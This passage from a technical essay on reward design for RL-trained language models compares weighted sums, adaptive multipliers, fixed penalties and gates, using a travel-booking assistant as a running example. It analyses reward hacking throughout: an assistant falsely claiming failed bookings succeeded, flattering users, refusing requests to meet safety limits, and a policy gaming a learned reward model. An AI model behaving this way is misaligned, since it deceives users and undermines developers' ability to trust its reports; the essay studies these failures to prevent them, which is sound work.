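In the Safe RLHF version of Llama, very safe replies offset unsafe ones, so the average cost is far below zero even though nearly a quarter of the replies are unsafe. RePO improved safety while slightly raising helpfulness on both models, whereas Safe RLHF lowered helpfulness. The absolute safety figures of 96.08% and 91.46% are less trustworthy, because they come from the same cost model used to train RePO, and GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's replies unsafe.

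RePO would change less for the travel assistant, because its safety cost C is already either 0 or 1 and replacing C with max(C, 0) has no effect. The method then amounts to a limit of zero with a penalty that can't fall. The 0.8% of false claims would then raise λ by 0.0008 per update and remove the gain from lying after 88 updates.

A developer who knows which users are at risk can react faster by giving that group a separate limit and multiplier. At a 40% violation rate, the group's multiplier would pass 0.07 in two updates. But a group that makes up 2% of a 512-reply batch accounts for only about ten replies, so its violation rate would need averaging over many batches, and the method can't protect a group that nobody has identified. The alternative is a gate, which tests each reply separately, so a low average violation rate can't hide violations in a small group.

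### High-confidence limits

A policy can also meet the limit on its training prompts by luck and break it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

mean cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ d

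K is larger when there is less data or when the developer demands more confidence. It is inflated further because training checks the same prompts repeatedly, which makes a policy look safer than it is.

The finished model then takes a test on the prompts set aside. The method calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

mean + t × standard deviation / √m

where m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t distribution. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Under its assumptions, the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is no higher than a figure the developer chooses.

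With that figure at 10%, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on a small Qwen model and found no failures. This is reasonable support, since a method that failed 10% of the time would pass all 30 trials only about 4% of the time. They also trained a Llama model under five limits on the average cost, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12, though each result comes from a single run. The extra caution did not make the model less helpful as judged by GPT-4, which preferred HC-RLHF's reply to Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30.

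For the travel assistant, the t-based bound would be a poor choice. If none of the test conversations contains a violation, the standard deviation is zero and so is the bound, even with only two conversations. The paper also describes a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. With no violations, it would need about 15,000 conversations to certify a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, while an exact binomial test needs 299.

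The guarantee covers the average score from a learned cost model, so it is subject to that model's errors and doesn't ensure safety for any particular group of users. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts may become more common after release or users may rephrase them to evade detection. A developer also weakens the guarantee by repeatedly retraining a model until it passes the same test.

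### Impossible limits and easy refusals

The multiplier method needs at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. Without one, λ can rise forever. Suppose the check for false claims raises a false alarm on 3% of honest conversations. Even a perfectly honest assistant then has a measured violation rate of 3%, and under a 1% limit each update adds 0.002 to λ. After 1,000 updates λ is at least 2, nearly 30 times the value needed to remove the incentive to lie, and the policy mostly learns to avoid false alarms.

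In their work on shadow prices, Chittepu and colleagues restrict λ to a finite range, partly because its best value may be infinite. Du and colleagues also cap it. A cap keeps a limit that can't be met from overwhelming the rest of the objective, but training can then end with the limit still broken and without any warning, whereas HC-RLHF reports the failure.

A model can meet many safety limits that look impossible by refusing requests. Du and colleagues defend Slater's condition by pointing out that a model could refuse harmful questions, though this would make it less helpful. If the travel assistant's refusals never set off a false alarm, it can lower the measured rate from 3% to 1% by turning away two customers in three.

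The model first starts refusing requests that it has little chance of completing. At a λ of 2, a 3% risk of a false alarm lowers the expected reward by 0.06, so leaving satisfaction aside, refusing gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of completing the booking is below 6%. As λ rises, refusing becomes the better choice on easier requests too.

A second limit, on needless refusals, can stop the model from meeting the safety limit by refusing too much. *Safety as a Budget* uses separate multipliers for harmful and benign prompts. The two limits must be compatible. If an airline allows 1% measured violations and 5% needless refusals, but its check wrongly flags 3% of honest conversations, no policy can meet both limits, and both multipliers will rise.

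### Errors in the cost model

A limit applies to the measured violation rate, which may be far from the true rate. If the check catches only one false claim in ten, a true rate of 15% appears as 1.5%. The multiplier then rises by 0.0005 per update instead of 0.014, and it stops rising while the assistant is still making false claims in 10% of conversations.

Dai and colleagues report that the cost models in Safe RLHF classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of replies correctly in the three rounds. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower accuracy, 57.8%, for the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from that project's own test data. The model caught all 534 unsafe replies but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. These results are hard to reconcile unless the tests used different cutoffs or examples. Pandit and colleagues' own classifier, trained on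 the same data, flagged 22 of the safe replies and missed 8 of the unsafe ones.

They trace the false alarms partly to the rankings. Five replies to one prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels. If a reply labeled safe is repeatedly ranked as slightly more harmful than another safe reply, the comparisons can push its cost above zero despite its label. In their simplified calculation, five replies are enough for this to happen. They also find that certain words raise the cost regardless of meaning. One reply that warned a user against social engineering scored as unsafe, apparently because it called the practice dangerous and unethical. Penalizing such replies more heavily would teach a model to drop its warnings.

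### The case for a plain penalty

Pandit and colleagues also argue for dropping the adaptive multiplier. Their objective charges a fixed price, but only for the part of the average cost above the limit:

maximize E[R] − λ × max(E[C] − d, 0)

They prove that if no reward exceeds R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as any policy that respects the limit. The proof is short when rewards are not negative. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so it scores at least zero. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε incurs a penalty greater than R_max, which is more than it can earn, so it scores below zero and can't be the best.

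Fixing λ removes the delay while it rises, prevents overshoot from accumulated violations, and leaves one less quantity to adjust during training. The objective still limits only the average, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not protect the unlucky 2% of users.

To separate the effect of the penalty from that of their new cost model, they trained all four combinations and had people judge the replies.

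| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, above the limit only | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed, above the limit only | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty helped with both cost models, by 18.3 percentage points with the better one and 6.3 with the other. Improving the measurement of harm on its own helped more than changing the penalty. The prompts came from a collection the researchers designed around the weaknesses they saw in Safe RLHF, so the margins may be smaller on other prompts.

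Someone still has to choose λ. *SafeDojo* objects to fixed penalties because they make the balance between task and safety sensitive to a number set by hand. The theorem is little help in choosing that number. The travel assistant's reward is at most 1.1, so keeping the violation rate within half a percentage point of the limit requires a λ of 220, about 3,000 times the value that removes the gain from lying.

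Pandit and colleagues chose their penalty value by experiment and concede that it depends on the task. In one test, a penalty of 30 led their cost model to classify every reply as safe, but suppressed many useful replies near the safety boundary. Dai and colleagues' poor results with fixed penalties don't settle whether fixed penalties can work, because theirs applied to every reply's cost, even when the average was within the limit.

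A plain penalty is the better choice when the developer can bound how much reward a violation gains. At a satisfaction weight of 0.1, a false claim about a failed booking can gain at most 0.1. Any penalty above that removes the incentive, provided the check is reliable and GRPO's division doesn't interfere. But if the airline later raises the satisfaction weight to 0.5, the false claim gains 0.35 and the old penalty no longer deters it. An adaptive multiplier resting at 0.07 would rise to match the new gain within 20 updates once the violation rate returned to 15%, without anyone having to notice that the old value was out of date.

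## Paying for satisfaction only when the task succeeds

A fixed penalty and an adaptive multiplier both have to outweigh whatever the policy gains from a violation. A gate removes the gain itself. If the travel assistant can earn its satisfaction reward only by making the right booking, the combined reward becomes

R = w₁ × success + w₂ × success × satisfaction − w₃ × safety cost

Success is 0 or 1, so the middle term equals w₂ × satisfaction for a correct booking and zero for anything else. The table shows how this hard gate scores the four replies from the weighted-sum example, with the same weights of 1, 0.5 and 2.

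| Reply | R, weighted sum | R, gated | Advantage, weighted sum | Advantage, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books the right flight, curtly | 1.20 | 1.20 | +1.41 | +1.61 |
| Books it warmly, but reads out another passenger's itinerary | −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.37 | −1.15 |
| Books nothing and claims success | 0.45 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.23 |
| Books nothing and admits it | 0.10 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.23 |

The false claim now scores the same as the honest admission at any satisfaction weight. In the earlier group of eight failed bookings, where the single false claim had an advantage of +2.65, every reward and every advantage is now zero.

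However, the gate doesn't reward honesty. If the reference model lies in 1% of cases where a booking can't be completed, the best gated policy under a drift penalty also lies in 1% of them.

The safety penalty has to apply whether or not the task succeeds. Otherwise the assistant could disclose an itinerary without penalty in any conversation where the booking failed. A developer can also make safety a second condition for the satisfaction reward, which would lower the score of the warm booking with the disclosure from −0.60 to −1.

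If no reply breaks a safety rule, a correct booking scores at least w₁ and a failed one scores zero, so even a very large satisfaction weight can't make a failure outscore a success. A curt reply that makes a correct booking can still get a negative advantage, as it can under a weighted sum, if most of the other replies are correct and more pleasant.

### Gating an easy reward on a harder one

Liu and colleagues tested a hard gate after finding that smaller weights barely weakened their length reward. They repeated their math experiment with the same 4,000-token limit, but only correct answers could earn the length reward. The table shows results for AIME and the average of the five benchmarks, with correctness and length weighted equally.

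| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | Average accuracy | Average over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |

With GDPO, AIME accuracy fell without the gate and rose with it, but the gate also raised the share of AIME replies over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate, a wrong answer gets no reward for being short, so training puts less pressure on the model to shorten its work on problems it often gets wrong. The training curves fit this explanation, since correctness dropped only slightly early in training when the gate was used.

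Under GRPO, however, lowering the length weight worked better than gating. The gated model reached 53.3% on AIME with 29.2% of replies over the limit, while an ungated model with a length weight of 0.25 reached the same accuracy with 4.9% over. Even the gain under GDPO is hard to attribute to better priorities alone, because the gated model also had more room to work through hard problems.

Changing the weight had a more consistent effect after gating. As Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the share of AIME replies over the length limit rose from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2% under GRPO, and from 12.3% to 31.9%, 32.1% and 32.8% under GDPO. Only the direction of the change is predictable, since nearly all of GDPO's increase came from the first step, so a developer who gates satisfaction should still try several weights.

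### Gating a learned score

A length limit is an exact test, while predicted satisfaction comes from a model that the policy may learn to fool. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, gated a learned score of this kind. Their policy writes out its reasoning and then a program, and its reward is

R = format + tests passed + (tests passed × reasoning score)

The format reward is 1 if the reply has the required structure. "Tests passed" is 1 only if the program passes every test. The reasoning score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a reward model. To train that model, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved and deliberately flawed versions of it. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

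On 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning that the researchers had checked by hand, it picked the good reasoning only 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, the policy trained with the gated score averaged 58.5% across several code benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for a policy trained on format and tests alone.

The same reasoning score did harm when Fan and colleagues added it to the other rewards without the gate. It rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps, while performance on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, stagnated. They also tried multiplying the score by the share of tests passed, so a program that passed 80% of its tests received 80% of its reasoning score. This worked better than adding the score but worse than the hard gate. These comparisons covered only the first 500 training steps of one small model.

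The result suggests that a gate can make a mediocre reward model useful, which is encouraging for training on satisfaction. But good reasoning helps a model write correct programs, while a pleasant tone does little to help an assistant find the right flight, so gating satisfaction is more likely to prevent harm than to raise the success rate.

A hard gate also doesn't distinguish among successful replies. If every program in a group passes, the reasoning score alone determines the advantages. Fan and colleagues count this as a benefit, since the group would otherwise contribute nothing to training. For the travel assistant, the satisfaction weight still cancels under GRPO when all eight bookings are correct, so it still needs GDPO, or GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Although the gate prevents the satisfaction model from rewarding a failed booking, the model can still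 reward flattery in a reply that books correctly.

At least one commercial search product is trained with a correctness gate. In April, Perplexity (2026) published research on how it trains models to answer questions from search results. Company posts reproduced in PulseAugur's *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers* describe a reward that combines correctness, preference and efficiency. Preference counts only when the answer is correct, so that the model doesn't learn to write wrong answers that sound better. Perplexity says its trained Qwen models match or beat GPT models on factuality at a lower cost, and that one already handles a significant part of its daily traffic. This shows that such a gate is practical in a live product, but we can't tell how much the gate contributed because the comparison covers the whole training process.

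How a developer combines the scores after the gate opens can also matter. In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about images and video. If accuracy is below a threshold, the reward is the accuracy score alone. Otherwise, it is a weighted average of accuracy, reasoning quality and how well the reply points to the right objects in the image.

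If accuracy is graded, averaging can give a less accurate answer a higher reward. With a threshold of 0.5 and equal weights, an answer with an accuracy of 0.45 gets 0.45, while a fully accurate answer with zeros on the other two scores gets only 0.33. Tan and colleagues avoid this because their accuracy scores are all 0 or 1. A developer with a graded success check can avoid it by adding satisfaction as a bonus instead of averaging it in.

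### Keeping scores within bands

A hard gate treats all failures alike, which wastes information if some failures are better than others or if the check has wrongly rejected some correct replies. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, address this with HERO, which uses a reward model to rank passing replies among themselves and failing replies among themselves, but not to rank one group against the other.

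HERO first splits a group of replies by whether they passed the check. Within each part, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Calling the rescaled score q, the reward is

- −α + 2αq for a reply that failed the check
- 1 − β + 2βq for a reply that passed

Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers, so failures score between −0.05 and 0.05 and successes between 0.95 and 1.05. For problems that were harder to check, they widened these ranges by setting α and β to 0.1.

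They compared HERO with simpler rewards by training a small Qwen model on 2,000 math problems. The table gives average accuracy on four standard tests and accuracy on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check.

| Reward | Standard tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Weighted sum, 10% on the checker | 57.6% | 60.2% |
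| Weighted sum, 50% on the checker | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Weighted sum, 90% on the checker | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO, all prompts weighted equally | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO, more weight on prompts with varied scores | 62.0% | 73.2% |

None of the three weighted sums did much better than the checker alone, although they used the same reward model as HERO. The bands made that model useful even without the extra weighting of prompts. The HardVerify-Math test used only one answer per problem, so a difference of three or four points could be due to chance, but HERO's lead over the weighted sums is much larger.

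Tao and colleagues report that ranking the failures helped more than ranking the successes. This makes sense in math because one of the rule-based checkers they examined rejected about 32% of the correct answers on HardVerify-Math, though it accepted no wrong ones. Some of the "failures" were therefore correct, and a reward model trained to judge mathematics can recover some of them.

Using a satisfaction model in the lower band is dangerous because, among failed bookings, it predicts the best customer reaction when the assistant lies. The false claim therefore gets 0.05 and the honest admission gets −0.05. This gap is small compared with a reward of 0.95 for a successful booking, but when all eight bookings in a group fail, GRPO scales it up, and a single false claim again gets an advantage of +2.65. A developer can keep satisfaction in the upper band and set α to zero, or base the lower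 band on a score that tracks progress on the task.

### A gate that only partly closes

Search answers have to meet several requirements at once, and few of them can be checked exactly. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a soft gate for such requirements. They trained SearchLLM, the model that writes search answers on RedNote, a large Chinese content platform. Nine bottom-line criteria cover made-up claims, basic quality and format. A second set covers what makes an answer useful, such as putting the main point first and avoiding repetition. Rules score format and length, and a language model scores the rest.

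If s₁ to sₘ are the bottom-line scores, each between 0 and 1, and U is the weighted average of the usefulness scores, the reward is

R = B × U

B = exp[(1/m) × the sum of log((sᵢ + δ) / (1 + δ))]

B is the geometric mean of the m adjusted scores, which is the m-th root of their product. If δ were zero, a single score of zero would make B zero and close the gate completely, but log B would then be undefined, and tiny changes in a score near zero would cause huge changes in log B. The small constant δ avoids both problems by keeping B above zero, which lets some reward through.

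B depends on the number of criteria, m, as well as on δ. If one criterion is at 0 and the others are at 1, then B = (δ / (1 + δ))^(1/m).

| Number of criteria | B with δ = 0.1 | B with δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues used 0.01. With nine criteria, an answer that completely fails one still keeps 60% of its reward. It can outscore an answer that fails none but is less than 60% as useful. The penalty is larger when criteria overlap. For example, a made-up claim in the opening sentence may fail two of them, which lowers B to 0.36.

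A soft gate has the advantage of penalizing good answers less than a hard gate does when judges wrongly fail them. In tests against human experts, the judges for six of the bottom-line criteria were right between 78% and 94% of the time. Suppose each of nine judges wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others. A hard gate that required all nine to pass would reject 37% of good answers, while the soft gate would lower the reward for most of those by 40%.

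Wu and colleagues compared the soft gate with a weighted sum of the same scores, and the gated model scored higher in six of seven categories. The score for avoiding made-up claims rose from 0.971 with the weighted sum to 0.984 with the gate, and the score for using evidence well rose from 0.586 to 0.709. Basic answer quality, one of the bottom-line categories, fell slightly from 0.991 to 0.988. These scores come from the same reward system that trained the models, so they may overstate the gains. In a blind comparison of answers to 1,000 queries, experts also preferred the gated model to the baselines they saw.

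In a live test on RedNote, the share of sessions in which users spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03%, and repeat searches fell by 2.81%. The test compared the new model with the previous production model, which had no reinforcement learning, so the result supports the new training process as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. Also, a user spending more than five seconds on an answer is only weak evidence that the answer was correct.

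The next table shows each kind of reward for four travel-assistant replies. The weights are 1 for success and 0.5 for satisfaction, and both bands have a half-width of 0.05. The soft gate treats the booking as one of nine criteria, with the other eight at 1.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Bands | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct booking, warm | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
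| Correct booking, curt | 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| No booking, false claim | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| No booking, honest admission | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.12 |

The soft gate rewards the false claim more than a real booking made curtly, which even the weighted sum doesn't do. If the lie made the response fail another of the nine criteria, its reward would fall to 0.32, still more than the honest admission earns. When every booking in a group fails, the soft gate multiplies all the rewards by 0.60, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

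A developer who wants a stricter soft gate can multiply the criterion scores without taking the root. One failed criterion then removes 99% of the reward, so a criterion that catches lies is enough to make the false claim score lower than the admission. But small flaws add up, and a reply that scores 0.9 on all nine criteria would get only 39% of the full reward. Using only the lowest score would give it 90%, but improving any other criterion wouldn't raise the reward. For a travel assistant with an exact check on the booking, the hard gate is simpler and gives no reward for satisfaction when the booking fails.

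### When every reply fails

The hard gate's most obvious drawback is that a group provides no signal when all its replies fail. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 41.7% of the prompts in one math dataset and 79.2% in a harder one. After one pass through the training data with GRPO, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%. They also point out that the drift penalty still acts on groups where every reply fails, so the policy may move back toward the reference model on the hardest prompts.

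No signal is still better than the weighted sum's signal, which favors the failed attempt that pleases the user most. The developer still needs to find a better signal for these groups.

One option is to sample more replies per prompt. If each reply has a 5% chance of success, a batch of eight fails entirely 66% of the time, while a batch of 32 does so only 19% of the time. The larger batch takes four times as much computing, and it can't help when the success rate is zero.

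Another approach is to score each step of the reasoning. VeriGate uses the ordinary success check whenever a group contains both successes and failures, and uses a process reward model to score the steps only when every reply fails. Each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The method then normalizes these sums across the group, so a habit that raises every sum by the same amount gives no advantage. Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion.

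Crediting each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones favors earlier steps. If all four steps of a reply score 0.5, the sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, even though the steps were equally good. Longer replies can also get larger sums. In a booking task, the developer could instead check a few facts in the system's log, such as whether the assistant searched for the right date, chose the right route and entered the right passenger. Each passed check could earn a small part of the success reward, as long as the assistant gets no satisfaction reward unless the whole task succeeds.

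### Good conduct after a failure

Sometimes no reply can succeed, for example because the booking system is down. The assistant can still behave well or badly, but a hard gate gives the same zero to a lie, a bare admission of failure and an honest report that suggests another flight.

The remedy is to define what counts as success when the booking can't be made. Wu and colleagues do something similar by including proper refusal in their bottom-line criteria, which means SearchLLM should decline to answer when the search results contain no evidence. For the travel assistant, the check could require that the log contains a booking error, the database is unchanged and the assistant has told the customer that the booking failed. If passing this check earns 0.5 and opens the gate, the replies score as follows.

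| Reply after a booking error | Check | Satisfaction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure and suggests another flight | Pass | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Admits the failure | Pass | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Claims success | Fail | 0.9 | 0 |

Satisfaction now favors the more helpful of the two honest replies. If one reply in a group of eight makes the false claim and the other seven only admit the failure, the false reply's advantage is −2.65, compared with +2.65 under the weighted sum.

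Rewarding honest reports of failure can also encourage the assistant to give up too soon. Leaving satisfaction aside, suppose a correct booking earns 1, a wrong booking 0 and an honest report of failure 0.5. The policy then gets a higher expected reward by stopping whenever its chance of making the right booking is below 50%. Lowering the reward for reporting failure to 0.1 would lower that threshold to 10%. It is safer to reward a report of failure only when the log shows a real booking error, as long as the assistant can't cause the error itself, for instance by submitting an invalid date.

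Some rewards can be left outside the gate because they matter whether or not the task succeeds. Liu and colleagues did this when they trained a model to write code. Only programs that passed every test could earn the length reward, but any program could earn a third reward for running without errors. With GDPO, adding this third reward cut the share of programs with errors on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the average share of tests passed barely changed. On Taco, another benchmark, errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. An honesty reward for the travel assistant could work the same way, though it might also reduce successful bookings.

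### False passes and missing checks

The gate is only as reliable as the check for task success. Suppose the assistant places a temporary hold, the check counts it as a booking, and the customer's predicted satisfaction is 0.9. The reward is 1.45, compared with 1.20 for a real booking made curtly. A weighted sum would give the same two rewards, so the gate offers no protection once the check has passed a bad reply.

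A second check can help if it looks at different evidence. For example, the first might inspect the database while the second queries the airline's ticketing system for a valid ticket number. If each passes 5% of wrong bookings and their errors are independent, both will pass only 0.25%. If both checks mistake a temporary hold for a completed booking, the second does not help catch that error.

Requiring both checks will also reject more correct bookings. The developer can limit this by using the ordinary check for the success reward and requiring both checks only for the satisfaction reward. A correct booking that the second check wrongly rejects then loses at most 0.5 and still earns the 1 for success. The temporary hold would also still earn 1, so this split protects only the satisfaction reward, and the first check still needs fixing.

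Open questions, such as whether Lisbon is pleasant in March, have no success check, so the gate's effect depends on how the developer codes the missing value. If it counts as a failure, the gate is always closed and the assistant learns nothing from these prompts. If it counts as a success, satisfaction alone decides the update, as it would without a gate.

Tao and colleagues showed the risk of leaving a learned score unchecked. They trained a model on the reward model's scores alone, using math problems that their rule-based checker couldn't confirm. The average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within the first 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard math test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% by step 100, and was close to zero by step 150.

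Developers therefore need another condition for the gate. For the question about Lisbon, a program could check any temperatures in the reply against climate records and confirm that any links exist. Satisfaction would then rank the replies that pass. Where no fact can be checked, a separate model can judge whether the reply answers the question and avoids unsupported claims, as in SearchLLM. Meta has similarly proposed gating predicted hearts on helpfulness. A model judge is easier to exploit than a database lookup, so developers still need to limit satisfaction's influence on these prompts.

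## Choosing the weights, floors and gates

A developer should decide whether each requirement gets a weight, a floor or a gate before choosing any numbers. A weight suits something the developer is willing to trade, such as a little cheerfulness for more completed bookings. A floor suits something that may go wrong occasionally but not often, such as needlessly refusing a request. A gate suits a requirement that a reply must meet before its other qualities count. For the travel assistant, telling the truth about a failed booking is such a requirement, because a pleasant tone doesn't make up for a user arriving at the airport without a ticket.

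Settling the forms first also shortens the search for numbers, because each requirement that an exact gate can handle leaves one fewer weight to tune. Han and colleagues needed 256 H100 chips for one to two days to train one version of Meta's chatbot, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 chip-hours. Trying every combination of five values for each of two weights would take 25 such runs.

### What published rankings settle

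Two companies published rankings in September and October 2026 that can serve as a starting point. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revision of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The revision is built on five values: following human intent faithfully, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's agency and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

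OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its principles mostly by level of authority, though OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that the highest-level rules can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that even implicit cues can override. A developer could treat the highest-level rules as preconditions and choose qualities to weight from the guidelines.

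The Spec also gives user satisfaction a limited role. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that feedback counts as evidence of the style a user prefers, but that the model should not slant an answer toward what it guesses the user wants to hear. A training objective that followed this rule would use satisfaction to rank two wordings of an accurate answer, but not to rank a flattering answer against an accurate one.

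Two of the Spec's examples involve requests the travel assistant could receive. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a business trip to London with a $4,000 cap, which the model must not exceed even if doing so would serve the user. In the other, a user asks the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but customer service grants exceptions only to bereaved travelers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

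Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks rules above task success just as firmly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the Code comes first, then the policies of the business operating the model, then the user's instructions. Neither operators nor users can override the Code's absolute constraints or its requirements for human control. The model should fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it, and Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'* adds that breaking a rule is itself a failure.

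Turning that ranking into a reward takes some care. The table shows scores for two replies to the request about the fee. Success has a weight of 1, satisfaction has a weight of 0.5, and the satisfaction scores are invented.

| Reply | Fee waived | Satisfaction | Satisfaction gated on success | Breaking a rule earns 0 | Breaking a rule earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a bereavement | 1 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 0 | −1 |
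| Admits failure and asks about paying | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate on satisfaction doesn't help here, because the lie does get the fee waived. Counting the lie as a failure removes its reward but leaves the two replies tied, so training doesn't favor the honest one. To match Microsoft's ranking, an honest failure has to score higher than a success that breaks a rule. The developer can penalize the violation or give a small reward for the honest report. In a plain weighted sum, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5, the maximum for success and satisfaction combined.

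Training can't guarantee that a precondition is met, so some of the protection should be outside the model. Under Microsoft's draft, models should use only the access a task requires. An airline can go further and give the assistant credentials that open only the logged-in customer's records.

### What the rankings leave open

Neither document gives the numbers needed for training. OpenAI's five values often conflict, as thezvi points out, and the list doesn't specify how much care, for example, to give up for human agency. Microsoft wants models to balance the risk of enabling harm against the risk of refusing a legitimate request, in proportion to the likelihood and severity of the harm. A developer still has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one disclosure.

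A rule that nobody may override implies a violation rate of zero, but no finite test can establish that. If about 3,000 test conversations contain no violations, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.1%. The developer has to choose both the confidence level and the maximum acceptable rate.

Some of the values also lack agreed measures. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes Microsoft's plan to evaluate 15 behaviors by breaking each into traits that a grader can score. Microsoft acknowledges that many of the behaviors may conflict and that suitable measures of human wellbeing remain an open question.

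Both documents describe intentions. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Microsoft hasn't trained its current models on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rankings help sort requirements, but they aren't evidence that training can teach a model to follow that order.

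### Numbers for floors and gates

A floor needs to specify which conversations its percentage is measured over. Suppose 5% of the travel assistant's conversations include a legitimate request for the customer's own data, and all its needless refusals occur in those conversations. A limit of 1% of all conversations would let the assistant refuse one in five of those customers, while a limit of 1% of legitimate data requests would let it refuse one in a hundred. For an airline with 200,000 conversations a month, the first limit allows 2,000 needless refusals and the second allows 100. A manager can judge counts like these more easily than percentages.

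A gate based on a graded score needs a threshold. Suppose a model judge scores from 0 to 1 whether the assistant's answers to open questions avoid unsupported claims, and satisfaction counts only when that score is above the threshold. The airline has people label 1,000 replies from the current policy and finds 900 good and 100 bad. The last two columns assign a penalty of 1 to each wrongly rejected good reply and a penalty of 10 or 30 to each bad reply that passes.

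| Threshold | Good replies rejected | Bad replies passed | Cost at 10 to 1 | Cost at 30 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 40 | 418 | 1,218 |
| 0.7 | 72 | 15 | 222 | 522 |
| 0.9 | 270 | 5 | 320 | 420 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.7 if passing a bad reply is 10 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, and 0.9 if it is 30 times as harmful. The best choice changes at a ratio of about 20. The labels measure how well the judge works, but the ratio has to come from a judgment about harm. The airline also needs new labels as training proceeds, because the policy may learn to write bad replies that score above the threshold.

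A gate sometimes needs both a lower and an upper limit. For image captions, Ye and colleagues reward good writing only if the caption's length, divided by that of a reference caption, falls within a set range. Overlong captions can cover more of the image by padding, and very short ones can avoid mistakes by leaving things out. Ye and colleagues chose a range over a steady penalty for deviating from the reference length because such a penalty can push the model toward that length before it has explored alternatives. The number of questions the travel assistant asks could be gated the same way, since asking none leads to wrong bookings and asking fifteen annoys the customer.

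### Meta's sweep

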